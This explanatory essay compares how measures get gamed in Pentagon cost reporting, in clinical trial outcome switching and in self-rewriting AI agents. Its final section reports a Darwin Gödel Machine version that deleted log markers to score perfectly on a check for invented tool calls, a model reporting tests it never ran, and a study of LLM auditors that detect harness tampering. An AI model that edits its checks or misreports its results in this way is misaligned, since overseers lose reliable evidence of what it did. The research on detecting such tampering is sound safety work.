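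Adding the second baseline took little extra work because the Pentagon already collected the data, whereas rescoring AI systems under old criteria would at least require computing time. The second baseline also lets managers work toward a realistic current target.

However, the U.S. Code's *Critical cost growth in major defense acquisition programs* and the provisions printed with it allow the Pentagon to adopt a new original baseline after a critical breach. In the example, the new baseline could be about 169, and further small rises would not cause another critical breach until the cost reached about 253. Costs can still compound, but Congress is told of a critical breach each time the original baseline changes.

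Congress also reset the baselines of some existing programs. If a program was already more than 50 percent over its original baseline when the 2006 law took effect, its current baseline became its original one. Later reports on the program had to show both the new baseline and the true original. Officials could therefore stop holding the program to an estimate it had already exceeded, while Congress could still see how much the cost had risen.

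### More breaches, few cancellations

GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) lists 30 breaches in the eight years from 1997 to 2004 and 44 in the five years from 2005 to 2009. The largest group, 17, was in the reports for 2005, which the Pentagon released in April 2006, after the law had changed. Thirteen of the 17 were breaches of the original baseline. According to the Pentagon, 11 programs had a significant breach only because of the new rule. Much of the sudden increase therefore reflects a better measure and is weak evidence of whether costs were growing faster than before.

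An earlier peak has a similar explanation. There were 11 breaches in 2001, when a new administration took office and, by the Pentagon's account, began funding several programs based on higher independent estimates. Those programs breached partly because more realistic forecasts had replaced optimistic ones. Anyone who judges the Pentagon's management by the number of breaches would count that correction as a failure.

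Breaches later became less common. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports 24 in the ten years beginning in 2012, or 2.4 a year, compared with about 5.7 a year in the 13 years beginning in 1997. Possible reasons include tighter budgets, better estimates and fewer new programs. The Congressional Research Service noted in its earlier report that few analysts credit the Act itself. Future counts will be harder to compare with these because the defense act for fiscal 2026 raised the dollar thresholds that define a major program. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expects fewer programs to face the stricter requirements as a result.

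In 2009 Congress toughened the consequences of a critical breach. The secretary of defense must now terminate the program unless he or she certifies that it should continue. The burden of proof is on those who want to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger should not launch. A program that survives loses its most recent milestone approval, its permission to enter a phase such as full development or production. Managers must restructure the program and win that approval again.

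The Pentagon also has to investigate why the cost grew, and its investigations have corrected some convenient explanations. The Army blamed a 2009 breach in its Apache Block III helicopter program mainly on the addition of 56 newly built aircraft, which cost more than the upgraded older ones. Pentagon cost analysts estimated that the program would have had a critical breach even without the new aircraft.

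In 2011 Congress revisited the rules for smaller orders. If a smaller order causes a critical breach, the breach still counts and the Pentagon still reports it. But the program can keep its milestone approval if the smaller order accounts for nearly all the cost growth and was not itself a response to rising costs or other problems. This is better than zeroing out the increase, because officials can excuse the program without altering the measurement.

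Few programs have been canceled after a breach. The Congressional Research Service lists four up to 2016: the Navy Area Defense missile program in 2001, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008, and, after the 2009 reform, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of vehicle-mounted military radios. Three of the four cancellations followed breaches between 2007 and 2015, a period with 24 critical breaches. Even this count may overstate the law's effect, since GAO could not tell whether the breach caused the VH-71's cancellation. Of the 47 programs that breached between 1997 and 2009, 18 did so more than once.

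### The Sentinel missile

The best-known recent case is the 2024 critical breach by Sentinel, the Air Force's replacement for its Minuteman III nuclear missiles. The Pentagon certified the program anyway, while expecting the restructured version to cost 81 percent more than planned. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a budget watchdog, cites that figure in arguing for a stricter law.

Sentinel lost Milestone B, its approval for full development. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) reported that the Pentagon expected to make a new decision on it by the end of 2026. On December 5, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported that the approval was close to being renewed.

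The law allows the Pentagon to give Sentinel a new original baseline because the program's cost growth passed the critical threshold. Suppose unit cost has risen in line with the program's budget, from 100 to 181, and later reaches 220. That would be 120 percent above the first estimate but only 22 percent above the new baseline of 181, a significant breach rather than a critical one. The Pentagon would have to report the change of baseline to Congress, but anyone calculating the full increase would need to look up the old figure.

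The program is also changing. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the Air Force may need the land because it has revised its plans for Sentinel's infrastructure. The first estimate would then be for a somewhat different project. Comparing the two totals would still show how much more the country is paying, but not how much of the increase comes from bad estimating and how much from the new design.

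### Disclosure or control

The watchdog group POGO argues that the law "isn't working" and that a breach "rarely leads to cancellation". The Nunn-McCurdy Reform Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025 by Representative John Garamendi and others, would require the Pentagon to end a program within 90 days of its second critical breach and would make certifications public.

Defenders of the law can reply that its purpose was disclosure. McCurdy assumed that the prospect of a hostile reaction from Congress, the White House budget office or the public would make senior officials ask whether a program was still worth its newly reported cost. It may well be, since money already spent cannot be recovered and a weapon can remain the cheapest way to meet a need even after a large overrun. The number of cancellations is therefore a poor test of the Act, though managers have little to fear from a review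 that nearly always ends in approval.

Automatic cancellation would also give program managers more reason to avoid a breach by any means available. The Congressional Research Service cites a press report that the Marine Corps cut its planned purchase of AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58. The program manager reportedly said this was "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach." Changing the program to fit within existing thresholds is closer to gaming than to drift.

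The law has become better at disclosing costs since 2006, but it still has large gaps. It leaves out the cost of operating and maintaining weapons, which analysts put at two-thirds or more of the lifetime total. The process has also become slower. In 1983, the secretary's certification could come at most 97 days after the end of the quarter in which a critical breach occurred. By 2016, it could take 195 days, or 225 in some quarters, and Congress might have moved on to another budget by then.

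The original baseline is also only as accurate as the first estimate. GAO found that programs often underestimate development costs at the start, in some cases by 30 to 40 percent. If a program's true cost is 100 and the first estimate is 65, it will finish 54 percent over its baseline even if nothing goes wrong. Congress hoped the 2006 rule would encourage more realistic first estimates, since officials could no longer quietly replace a low one later. But a low estimate can still help a program win approval, and the breach may come years later, when other people are in charge.

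## Changed outcomes in clinical trials

Before a clinical trial starts, researchers name a primary outcome, the result they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, such as deaths within a year. They usually also name several secondary outcomes, which carry less weight. Outcome switching means naming one primary outcome in advance and reporting another. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review by Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), lists the usual forms. Researchers may demote the original primary outcome to secondary, omit it, add a new primary outcome, promote a secondary outcome to primary, or measure the same outcome at a different time.

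Outsiders can often detect a switch because many trials have a public, dated record of what the researchers planned to measure. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial before it starts if they want to publish the results there.

### How a switch produces a false success

By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 percent of the time. Suppose a treatment does nothing and researchers test k independent outcomes. Each has a 95 percent chance of correctly showing no effect, so the chance that at least one looks like a success is

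1 − 0.95^k

If a treatment has no effect and each outcome is tested independently at the 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false success is 5 percent with one outcome, about 23 percent with five, and about 40 percent with ten. Researchers who choose the primary outcome after seeing the results can report whichever one succeeded, and a reader who sees only that outcome will assume the risk of a false success was 5 percent.

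The formula somewhat overstates the chance of at least one false benefit. Most trials use a two-sided test, which splits the 5 percent between apparent benefit and apparent harm, so the chance is 2.5 percent for one outcome, 12 percent for five and 22 percent for ten. Outcomes in the same patients also tend to be correlated, which usually lowers the chance further.

Researchers can get a similar effect by keeping an outcome's name but changing its definition. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2018 reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of a bleeding outcome. The odds ratio compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups of patients, and a value of 1 means no difference. Across the eight definitions, it ranged from 0.23, a large and highly significant benefit, to 0.94, indistinguishable from no effect. The reanalysis showed how much the choice of definition could matter, but not that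 the original researchers had picked a favorable one.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart and circulatory disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 percent). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

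Switching primary outcomes could account for much of the difference. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome at the end, about half of these trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. They found that trials compared a treatment with a placebo about as often as before, so tougher comparisons are an unlikely explanation. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running the trials.

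The start dates are another reason for caution. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist, so their researchers must have registered them partway through or near the end. Only one of those 18 reported a benefit, so registration before the start of a trial cannot explain most of the fall, although having to register before publication might. All but one of the earlier trials began before 1990 and all of the later ones began in 1991 or afterwards, so the comparison is also between older and newer heart research.

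Differences in what the trials measured don't seem to explain why fewer of the later ones reported a benefit. About half of the earlier trials used intermediate measures such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, roughly 7 of 14 earlier ones reported a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones. The fall was real, but how much of it came from registration is unknown.

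### Letters to five journals

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether journals would correct switched outcomes once someone pointed them out. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's protocol (its detailed plan), or with its registry entry if no protocol from before the trial was public. Their standard was CONSORT, a widely endorsed guideline for reporting trials, which allows researchers to change outcomes if the paper discloses and explains the changes.

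By that standard, 58 of the 67 papers (87 percent) had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. One missing secondary outcome was enough to count, so this figure is not the share of trials with a switched main result. Thirteen papers (19 percent) failed to report a primary outcome anywhere. On average, each paper added 5.4 new outcomes without saying that they were new. The average trial had named about 14 outcomes in advance. If 14 outcomes were independent and the treatment did nothing, at least one would look significant about half the time.

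The team wrote to the journals about all 58 papers and posted its working online.

| Journal | Letters sent | Published | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 | Said it had no space to report every outcome |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 | Printed them after 150 days on average, mostly with authors' replies |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | Called the letters repetitive and vague |
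| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | Posted them online and printed two, with a critique |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 | Posted both online and formally corrected one paper |

The *New England Journal*'s editors wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", although CONSORT listed the journal as an endorser. Their point about space is hard to reconcile with the roughly three new outcomes per trial that the journal's papers added. They also said that any interested reader could compare a paper with its registry entry and protocol, which took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial.

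The *Annals* editors made a better argument when they wrote that outcomes chosen at the start can turn out to be poor ones, and that specifying them in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". This is a good reason to allow revision, but not to leave it undisclosed. The editors also preferred to judge papers against protocols because registry entries were often vague or out of date, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. In April 2016 the journal started requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

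In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyzed replies from 20 teams of authors. Some wrote that trials are hard work, or that they had not meant to manipulate anything. The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of blood pressure drugs, replied that they had registered every outcome before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. Goldacre and colleagues counted this defense as a mistake because, under CONSORT, researchers should disclose any change to outcomes made after a trial starts.

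Changing a trial's outcomes before unblinding is statistically much safer than changing them afterwards, because researchers who cannot tell which group did better cannot pick the outcome that favors the treatment. But unless the paper discloses the change and its date, readers have to trust that it was made before unblinding. For this trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three conflicting sets of outcomes from about the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

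The team judged replies to its own letters, which is an obvious source of bias. Its open records offer some protection, because authors and editors had good reason to look for errors, and the team knows of only two among the 756 discrepancies it reported. The *New England Journal* gave reporters a list of six supposed errors in the assessment of one trial, but the team concluded that all six objections were wrong. In one, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

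### How often outcomes still change

Later research shows that primary outcomes still change often, although the rate depends on what counts as a change. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) randomly sampled trials published from 2011 to 2015 in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combines the results of earlier articles. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) checked every past version of the registry entries for 1,746 trials at German university medical centers, then compared a sample of them with the published papers. Two narrower studies are *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, on trials in digestive and liver medicine, and *Assessing selective outcome reporting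 in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Trials | What counted as a change | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 389 | A different primary outcome, or different timing | 33% |
| *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* | 6,314 | Any mismatch in a primary outcome | 29–37% |
| *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* | 285 | A major mismatch, including timing | 27% |
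| Holst and colleagues | 292 | Any change to a primary outcome after the start | 55% |
| Holst and colleagues | 292 | A primary outcome added, dropped or swapped | 23% |
| Forbes and colleagues | 54 | A primary outcome added, dropped, swapped or redefined | 48% |

These studies do not show that most switches are attempts to produce a success. Chen and colleagues found that trials with a changed primary outcome reported treatment effects 16 percent larger, on average. When they left out trials with more than two groups of patients, the difference shrank to 4 percent and was no longer significant. In the 2023 review, an estimated 49 to 66 percent of discrepancies favored a significant result. About half might be expected to do so if switches were unrelated to results, so the bias may be modest. Some individual studies have found a much stronger bias. In one from 2009, cited by Prieto and colleagues,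 19 of 23 discrepancies favored a significant result.

The evidence on disclosure is clearer. Of the 161 trials in Holst's sample with any change to a primary outcome, 2 disclosed the change in the published paper. In 41 of the 292 trials, the paper matched the latest registry entry but not an earlier one, so a reviewer who checked only the current entry would have missed the discrepancy. Registries also let researchers edit an entry after the paper is published, and 131 of all 1,746 trials had a change to the primary outcome after publication.

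Forbes and colleagues found the same pattern in newer trials. In 51 sleep trials, researchers made a substantive change to at least one outcome. Nearly all of them did so after the main data collection had ended, and in 46 of the trials they disclosed the change in neither the registry nor the paper. The sample is small, and the broadest figure, that outcomes changed in 94 percent of trials, includes clarifications. All 54 trials had results posted to the registry, and some of the late edits may only have filled in details when the results were posted.

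More recorded changes don't always mean worse conduct. Holst and colleagues found changes within the registry entries of 47 percent of industry-sponsored trials and 14 percent of others, and suggest that companies may just keep their entries more up to date. Similarly, more recorded cost breaches in weapons programs didn't always mean worse conduct.

### Unchecked and vague entries

A registry entry can reveal a switched outcome only if researchers write it early enough and in enough detail. Of the 559 published trials that Chen and colleagues looked up, 92 were registered after the study was complete, and 74 had entries with a missing or unclear primary outcome. An entry that said only "bleeding" would be consistent with all eight definitions in the 2018 reanalysis. Holst and colleagues found that some entries became more specific over time, while others became less specific.

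Outcome reporting can be much more reliable in trials with good records. Prieto and colleagues cite a review of 600 trials in which the reviewers found a registry entry or protocol for only 123. The reviewers judged that 110 of those 123 had no risk of selectively reporting the primary outcome. Researchers who document their plans may also be more careful in other ways, so this doesn't establish that the other 477 trials were equally sound.

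A clear registry entry does little unless someone reads it. In one experiment described in the 2023 review, sending peer reviewers information about each study's registration did not reduce discrepancies. Another study tested whether it was practical for a journal to assign one reviewer specifically to look for discrepancies, but it was not designed to test whether this worked. Checking should take a journal less work than it took Goldacre's team, because an editor who suspects a discrepancy can ask the authors to explain it before publication.

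### Changing a trial by the rules

Clinical researchers can replace a poorly chosen outcome measure by amending the registry entry, which leaves the older versions available, and explaining the change in the paper. In one of the two disclosures that Holst and colleagues found, the researchers described the new outcome as a "more sensitive and direct measurement". Stating the reason lets readers judge whether they agree with it.

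The timing of a change matters as much as the record of it, because until unblinding, the people running a trial can fix a poorly chosen outcome without knowing whether the fix will help their treatment. In a long trial, though, someone has to look at the results early, in case the treatment is harming patients or is already so clearly effective that withholding it would be wrong. Many large trials give this job to an independent data monitoring committee, usually doctors and at least one statistician who have no other role in the trial. The committee sees the results for each group and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The investigators and the sponsor normally see only the recommendation.

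Under this arrangement, the investigators can propose a new outcome without knowing which one would succeed, and the committee that sees the results does not write the paper. At NASA, by contrast, Mulloy both knew the results and controlled the criterion. The separation between knowledge and control is weaker in trials where doctors and patients know who is receiving which treatment, because the investigators may guess how the results are going.

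An adaptive trial uses early results to change the trial itself. Researchers might drop a dose that isn't working, enroll more patients, or concentrate on the kind of patient who seems to benefit. They could even choose between two primary outcomes partway through, provided that the protocol gives the rule for choosing and the final test accounts for the choice. *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the changes must be "prospectively planned" for a trial to count as adaptive. Researchers therefore write the rules for changing the trial before they have any data.

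According to *FDA's Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on adaptive designs sets out principles for designing, running and reporting these trials, and the information companies should submit so that the agency can evaluate a design. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common rules, endorsed a draft international guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (E20), for public consultation on June 25, 2025. The European Union took comments until November 30 of that year, and the European Medicines Agency's page, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, is still worded as a consultation. According to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, the draft's principles include control of false successes, suitable estimates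 of the treatment's effect, and protection of the trial's integrity.

### Spreading an error allowance over several looks

Looking at the results repeatedly creates the same problem as testing many outcomes. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and researchers test one outcome five times as patients accumulate, planning to stop and declare success as soon as the result is significant at the 5 percent level. Their chance of a false success is about 14 percent. This is lower than the 23 percent for five independent outcomes because each look reuses the earlier data, but it is still nearly three times the intended 5 percent.

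Researchers can solve this by deciding in advance how to divide the 5 percent chance of a false success among all the trial's looks at the data. For instance, they could test at the 1 percent level at the first look, 1 percent at the second and 3 percent at the end. The chance of at least one false success is then at most the sum of the separate chances, or 5 percent. Once they have used the full 5 percent, they cannot enroll another hundred patients and test again at the usual level.

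Because the looks share data, statisticians can calculate slightly more generous thresholds that still keep the total at 5 percent. The table shows three ways to handle five evenly spaced looks. The last is the O'Brien–Fleming method, which leaves most of the allowance for the end.

| Rule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 | Chance of a false success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold every time | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | About 14% |
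| Same stricter threshold every time | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 5% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.0005% | 0.13% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 5% |

Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, a trial stops at the first interim look only if the result is overwhelming, and the final test is almost as lenient as it would be without early looks. The threshold changes between looks, but no one can adjust it in response to the results. Some acceptance tests for self-modifying AI agents use the same statistics.

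Stopping a trial early can lose useful information even when the primary result is right. Kaplan and Irvin note that PREVENT, a trial on recurrent blood clots and one of the two later successes in their sample, stopped early because the treatment was working. With full follow-up, it might also have shown whether the treatment reduced deaths.

Advance planning also covers only the changes that someone foresaw. Researchers who began trials in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic knew little about the disease and had good reasons to revise what they measured. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* reports that researchers changed the original primary outcome in 19 of 87 registry entries and justified 8 of those 19 changes in the publication, a far higher proportion than 2 out of 161.

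## Self-rewriting agents that altered their own scoring

An AI agent that rewrites its own program may be able to edit the records its score depends on. This happened in an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent built in 2025 by researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. A clinical trial registry, by contrast, keeps the old versions of an entry, so outsiders can still see whether researchers changed the outcome they planned to measure.

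### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their agent combines a fixed language model with a harness, the code that runs the model, gives it tools and records its work. The agent can edit the harness. The agent's first version had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

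The system keeps an archive of every version that works. In each iteration, it picks a parent from the archive, favoring versions with high scores and few offspring. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at a benchmark and proposes one improvement, which the parent makes to its own code. The system tests the child and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Unlike autoresearch, the system also keeps weaker versions, some of which later lead to better ones.

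Over 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The agent that scores highest on a small set of tasks is usually somewhat lucky as well as good, which probably explains much of the difference between 38 and 30.7 percent.

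Neither benchmark was a held-out test, one whose contents and results stay hidden from a system while it is being improved. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reprints the prompt used to choose the next improvement for SWE-bench. The prompt included the benchmark's private tests and an instruction not to tailor the improvement to any particular problem.

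The better evidence is that some of the gains carried over to another benchmark and a newer language model. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's share. With a newer model, it solved 59.5 percent of a 200-task SWE-bench sample, compared with 19 percent for the starting agent. The agent developed on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, solving 24.5 percent against the starting agent's 20. On 200 tasks, that would be nine more solved, which could easily be chance. Still, much of the improvement was real, and the edits behind it look like ordinary engineering, such as viewing files by line, replacing text precisely, and making several attempts before choosing the best.

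### A perfect score with the fault still there

The researchers wanted to fix a fault in the language model. When its input grew very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and a result as plain text without using the tool. In one case it reported six passing tests that it had never run. According to Sakana AI's article *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, these invented logs became part of the agent's context, so it later treated the tests as passed.

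In a separate run, the researchers scored each version on how well it avoided this fault. Whenever the agent really used a tool, its code wrote special markers into the log. If those markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version attempted three tasks and could earn up to two points on each, one for a log without imitated calls and one for using tools. The researchers told the agent to leave the markers alone, and they hid the checking functions from it.

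The best version that did not game the check averaged 1.67 out of a possible 2.0 points. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried various ways to remove invented tool use from the model's text. Another version scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers from the log. The check then found no imitation, although the model could still invent results.

The researchers discovered this by examining the code changes. The archive records which edits produced each version, and Sakana AI says this record let them catch the problem quickly. Judged by score alone, this version would have looked like the best in the archive. According to the article, markers disappeared "in some cases", so this was probably not the only one.

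It's hard to tell from the code whether the model was trying to cheat. A comment beside the edit describes a switch to a "structured format", as a programmer might when tidying up a log. Either way, the edit broke an explicit instruction. Zhang and colleagues also found that versions gamed the score more often when the agent could see the checking functions, which suggests that at least some of the gaming used knowledge of the check. They don't give the two rates, so it is unclear how much hiding the functions helped.

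Rescoring old results alone would not have exposed the change. The checking functions were the same as before and would have given the old logs the same scores; only the evidence they received had changed. To catch this by retesting, the researchers would have had to run the old and new versions with the same logging code, kept where the agent could not edit it.

Locking the scoring code would not prevent every kind of gaming, since agents can also exploit a weak measure without changing it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) studies that problem in thousands of runs in which agents optimized programs. The marker case is worse in one respect, because altering the log also destroyed evidence that could have exposed the problem.

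### HyperAgents and its fixed evaluator

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the step that proposed improvements. HyperAgents, built largely at Meta, removes that limit by combining the agent that solves tasks and the agent that rewrites it into one editable program, so it can change how it looks for improvements as well as how it solves tasks. The researchers tested it on coding, predicting whether conferences would accept papers, designing rewards for training a simulated robot, and grading mathematical proofs.

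On held-out tests, the median score for predicting paper acceptance rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing reviewer agent. The starting score is misleading, since the first version failed only because it didn't answer in the required format. The ability to improve agents also seemed to transfer to a new task. When the researchers applied rewriting agents developed on the paper and robotics tasks to grading mathematics, the median score rose by 0.63 in 50 iterations, while the original rewriting agent produced no median gain.

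Zhang and colleagues did not let the agent edit the evaluator, the task data or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. One reason they give is to "prevent evaluation gaming". They leave an editable evaluator to future work, although a related system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, replaces its evaluator according to a plan.

In a side experiment, the researchers let the agent rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The agent's rules led to a median score of 0.491 across the paper and robot tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the agent's rules helped.

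The agents also wrote their own evaluation code, which guided later changes but did not replace the official score. One version of the paper reviewer accepted 99 percent of papers and was right 49 percent of the time. The system's own bias check flagged the problem, and accuracy rose to 63 percent after a correction. Another piece of code compared the average of the last five scores with the average of the five before. Alone, that comparison has the weakness of a moving aspiration level, but the same code also kept the full history.

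### Looking for tampering in a harness

People found the marker case by looking at the right edit. Reading every edit in a long run would take far more work, so *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, September 2026) tests whether language models can do it. The paper uses "harness tampering" to mean misaligned changes to an agent's harness. Some make performance look better than it is, and others break a rule, such as one about access or record-keeping. In one example, two lines in a large and mostly harmless change replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it.

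They sort each case by the stage of the loop where it occurs and the obligation it breaks. The five stages are execution (running a version), evaluation (turning its output into scores or judgments), selection (deciding which versions to keep), recording (saving versions, results and decisions) and propagation (passing code, records or memory to later iterations). The false accuracy figure belongs under recording, because the evaluator had already calculated the correct one.

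| Obligation | What must be true | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | A score that no longer measures its stated target |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | A saved score that differs from the calculated one |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its set procedure | A modified evaluator |
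| Authorization and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | Use of held-out data |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files keep their required contents | An edited safety test |
| Provenance | Each item has the correct source, run and version | A fabricated reward record |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | Deleted tests |

Real edits aren't labeled by whether they break an obligation, so Wang and colleagues planted edits whose labels they knew. They took recorded changes from HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for better sequences of model calls. For each change, the language model GPT 5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. The pairing makes it harder for an auditor to succeed just by recognizing Sol's writing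 style.

The resulting tests contained about 1,800 samples for each of two tasks. In the easier task, the auditor saw a marked piece of code and had to say whether it was tampering. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 90.4 percent correct. In the harder task, the auditor had to find the tampering in the whole change.

| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Planted harmless edits flagged | Cost of the test |
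|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93.00 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.7% | 7.4% | $68.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, untrained | 48.2% | 35.2% | $3.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |

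Wang and colleagues suggest using the trained Qwen model for a first screening, since it finds most of the tampering. This seems to overrate the model, which flags harmless planted edits almost as often as tampered ones and may mainly have learned to recognize planted edits.

### What the auditor found in real runs

For the real runs they chose Luna, which cost about 3 percent as much as Sol. They applied it to published records from five systems, covering only the main runs. Two of the systems have not been mentioned yet: ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs other agents, and ScientistOne, an automated research system. ScientistOne doesn't evolve its own harness, but its agents can change the workspace they are tested in.

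| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings | Average in final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | Ancestry not recoverable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | 0.3 |

These shares may overstate real tampering, because the auditor, Luna, wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of harmless planted edits. One flagged edit is enough to count the whole iteration, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of edits. If the errors are independent, an iteration with three harmless edits has about an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm, roughly the share reported for AFlow. With 15 harmless edits, the chance is about 62 percent, close to the share for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

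Some of the findings may still be correct. The planted harmless edits were designed to resemble tampering, so Luna may flag ordinary code less often. Wang and colleagues also checked a sample of its predictions by hand, but their main text gives no error rate for real changes. Without one, readers can't tell what share of iterations really contained tampering.

Luna also missed a quarter of the planted cases, so some unflagged iterations may contain tampering. It could perform better or worse on real code than on the test, because another model in the same family wrote the planted examples. The two models may associate tampering with the same patterns, so the examples may leave out unfamiliar kinds that Luna would also miss.

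The differences between systems are also hard to interpret. ADAS had the highest rate even though its designing agent cannot rewrite itself and HyperAgents can edit far more of its own program. Larger changes give an auditor more code to flag, so the ranking may partly reflect how much code each system writes per iteration.

The categories are even less reliable. Luna named the correct place in the loop for 40.2 percent of planted cases and the correct obligation for 46 percent, counting missed cases as wrong. Among the cases it found, it got each right only a little over half the time. The audit's category breakdowns are therefore suggestive at best. It put 59 percent of the HyperAgents findings under evaluation and half under procedural integrity, while recording was prominent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, at 30 percent.

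The 59 percent figure is surprising because the agent could not alter HyperAgents' official evaluator. According to a Mintlify-hosted guide to the code, the system removes any changes to the evaluation code before scoring. The most likely explanation is that many findings concern the agents' own evaluation code, such as the trackers and bias checks. A fault in that code can mislead the agent about which changes helped without directly changing its official score.

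### Tampering without intent

The audit's findings on the Darwin Gödel Machine appear to contradict those of the system's creators. Luna flagged 63.1 percent of iterations, while Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior and described the modifications as "primarily focused on improving coding capabilities". Sakana AI went further and wrote that its reviews found changes "focused solely" on that goal.

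Much of the conflict disappears because the reviewers described what the changes were for, while the audit's labels depend only on the code before and after a change, not on intent or whether the agent gained anything. Suppose an agent shortens its logs so that the model can read them faster, and drops the failed attempts in the process. A reviewer could reasonably call this an attempt to improve coding, and an auditor could reasonably report an incomplete record.

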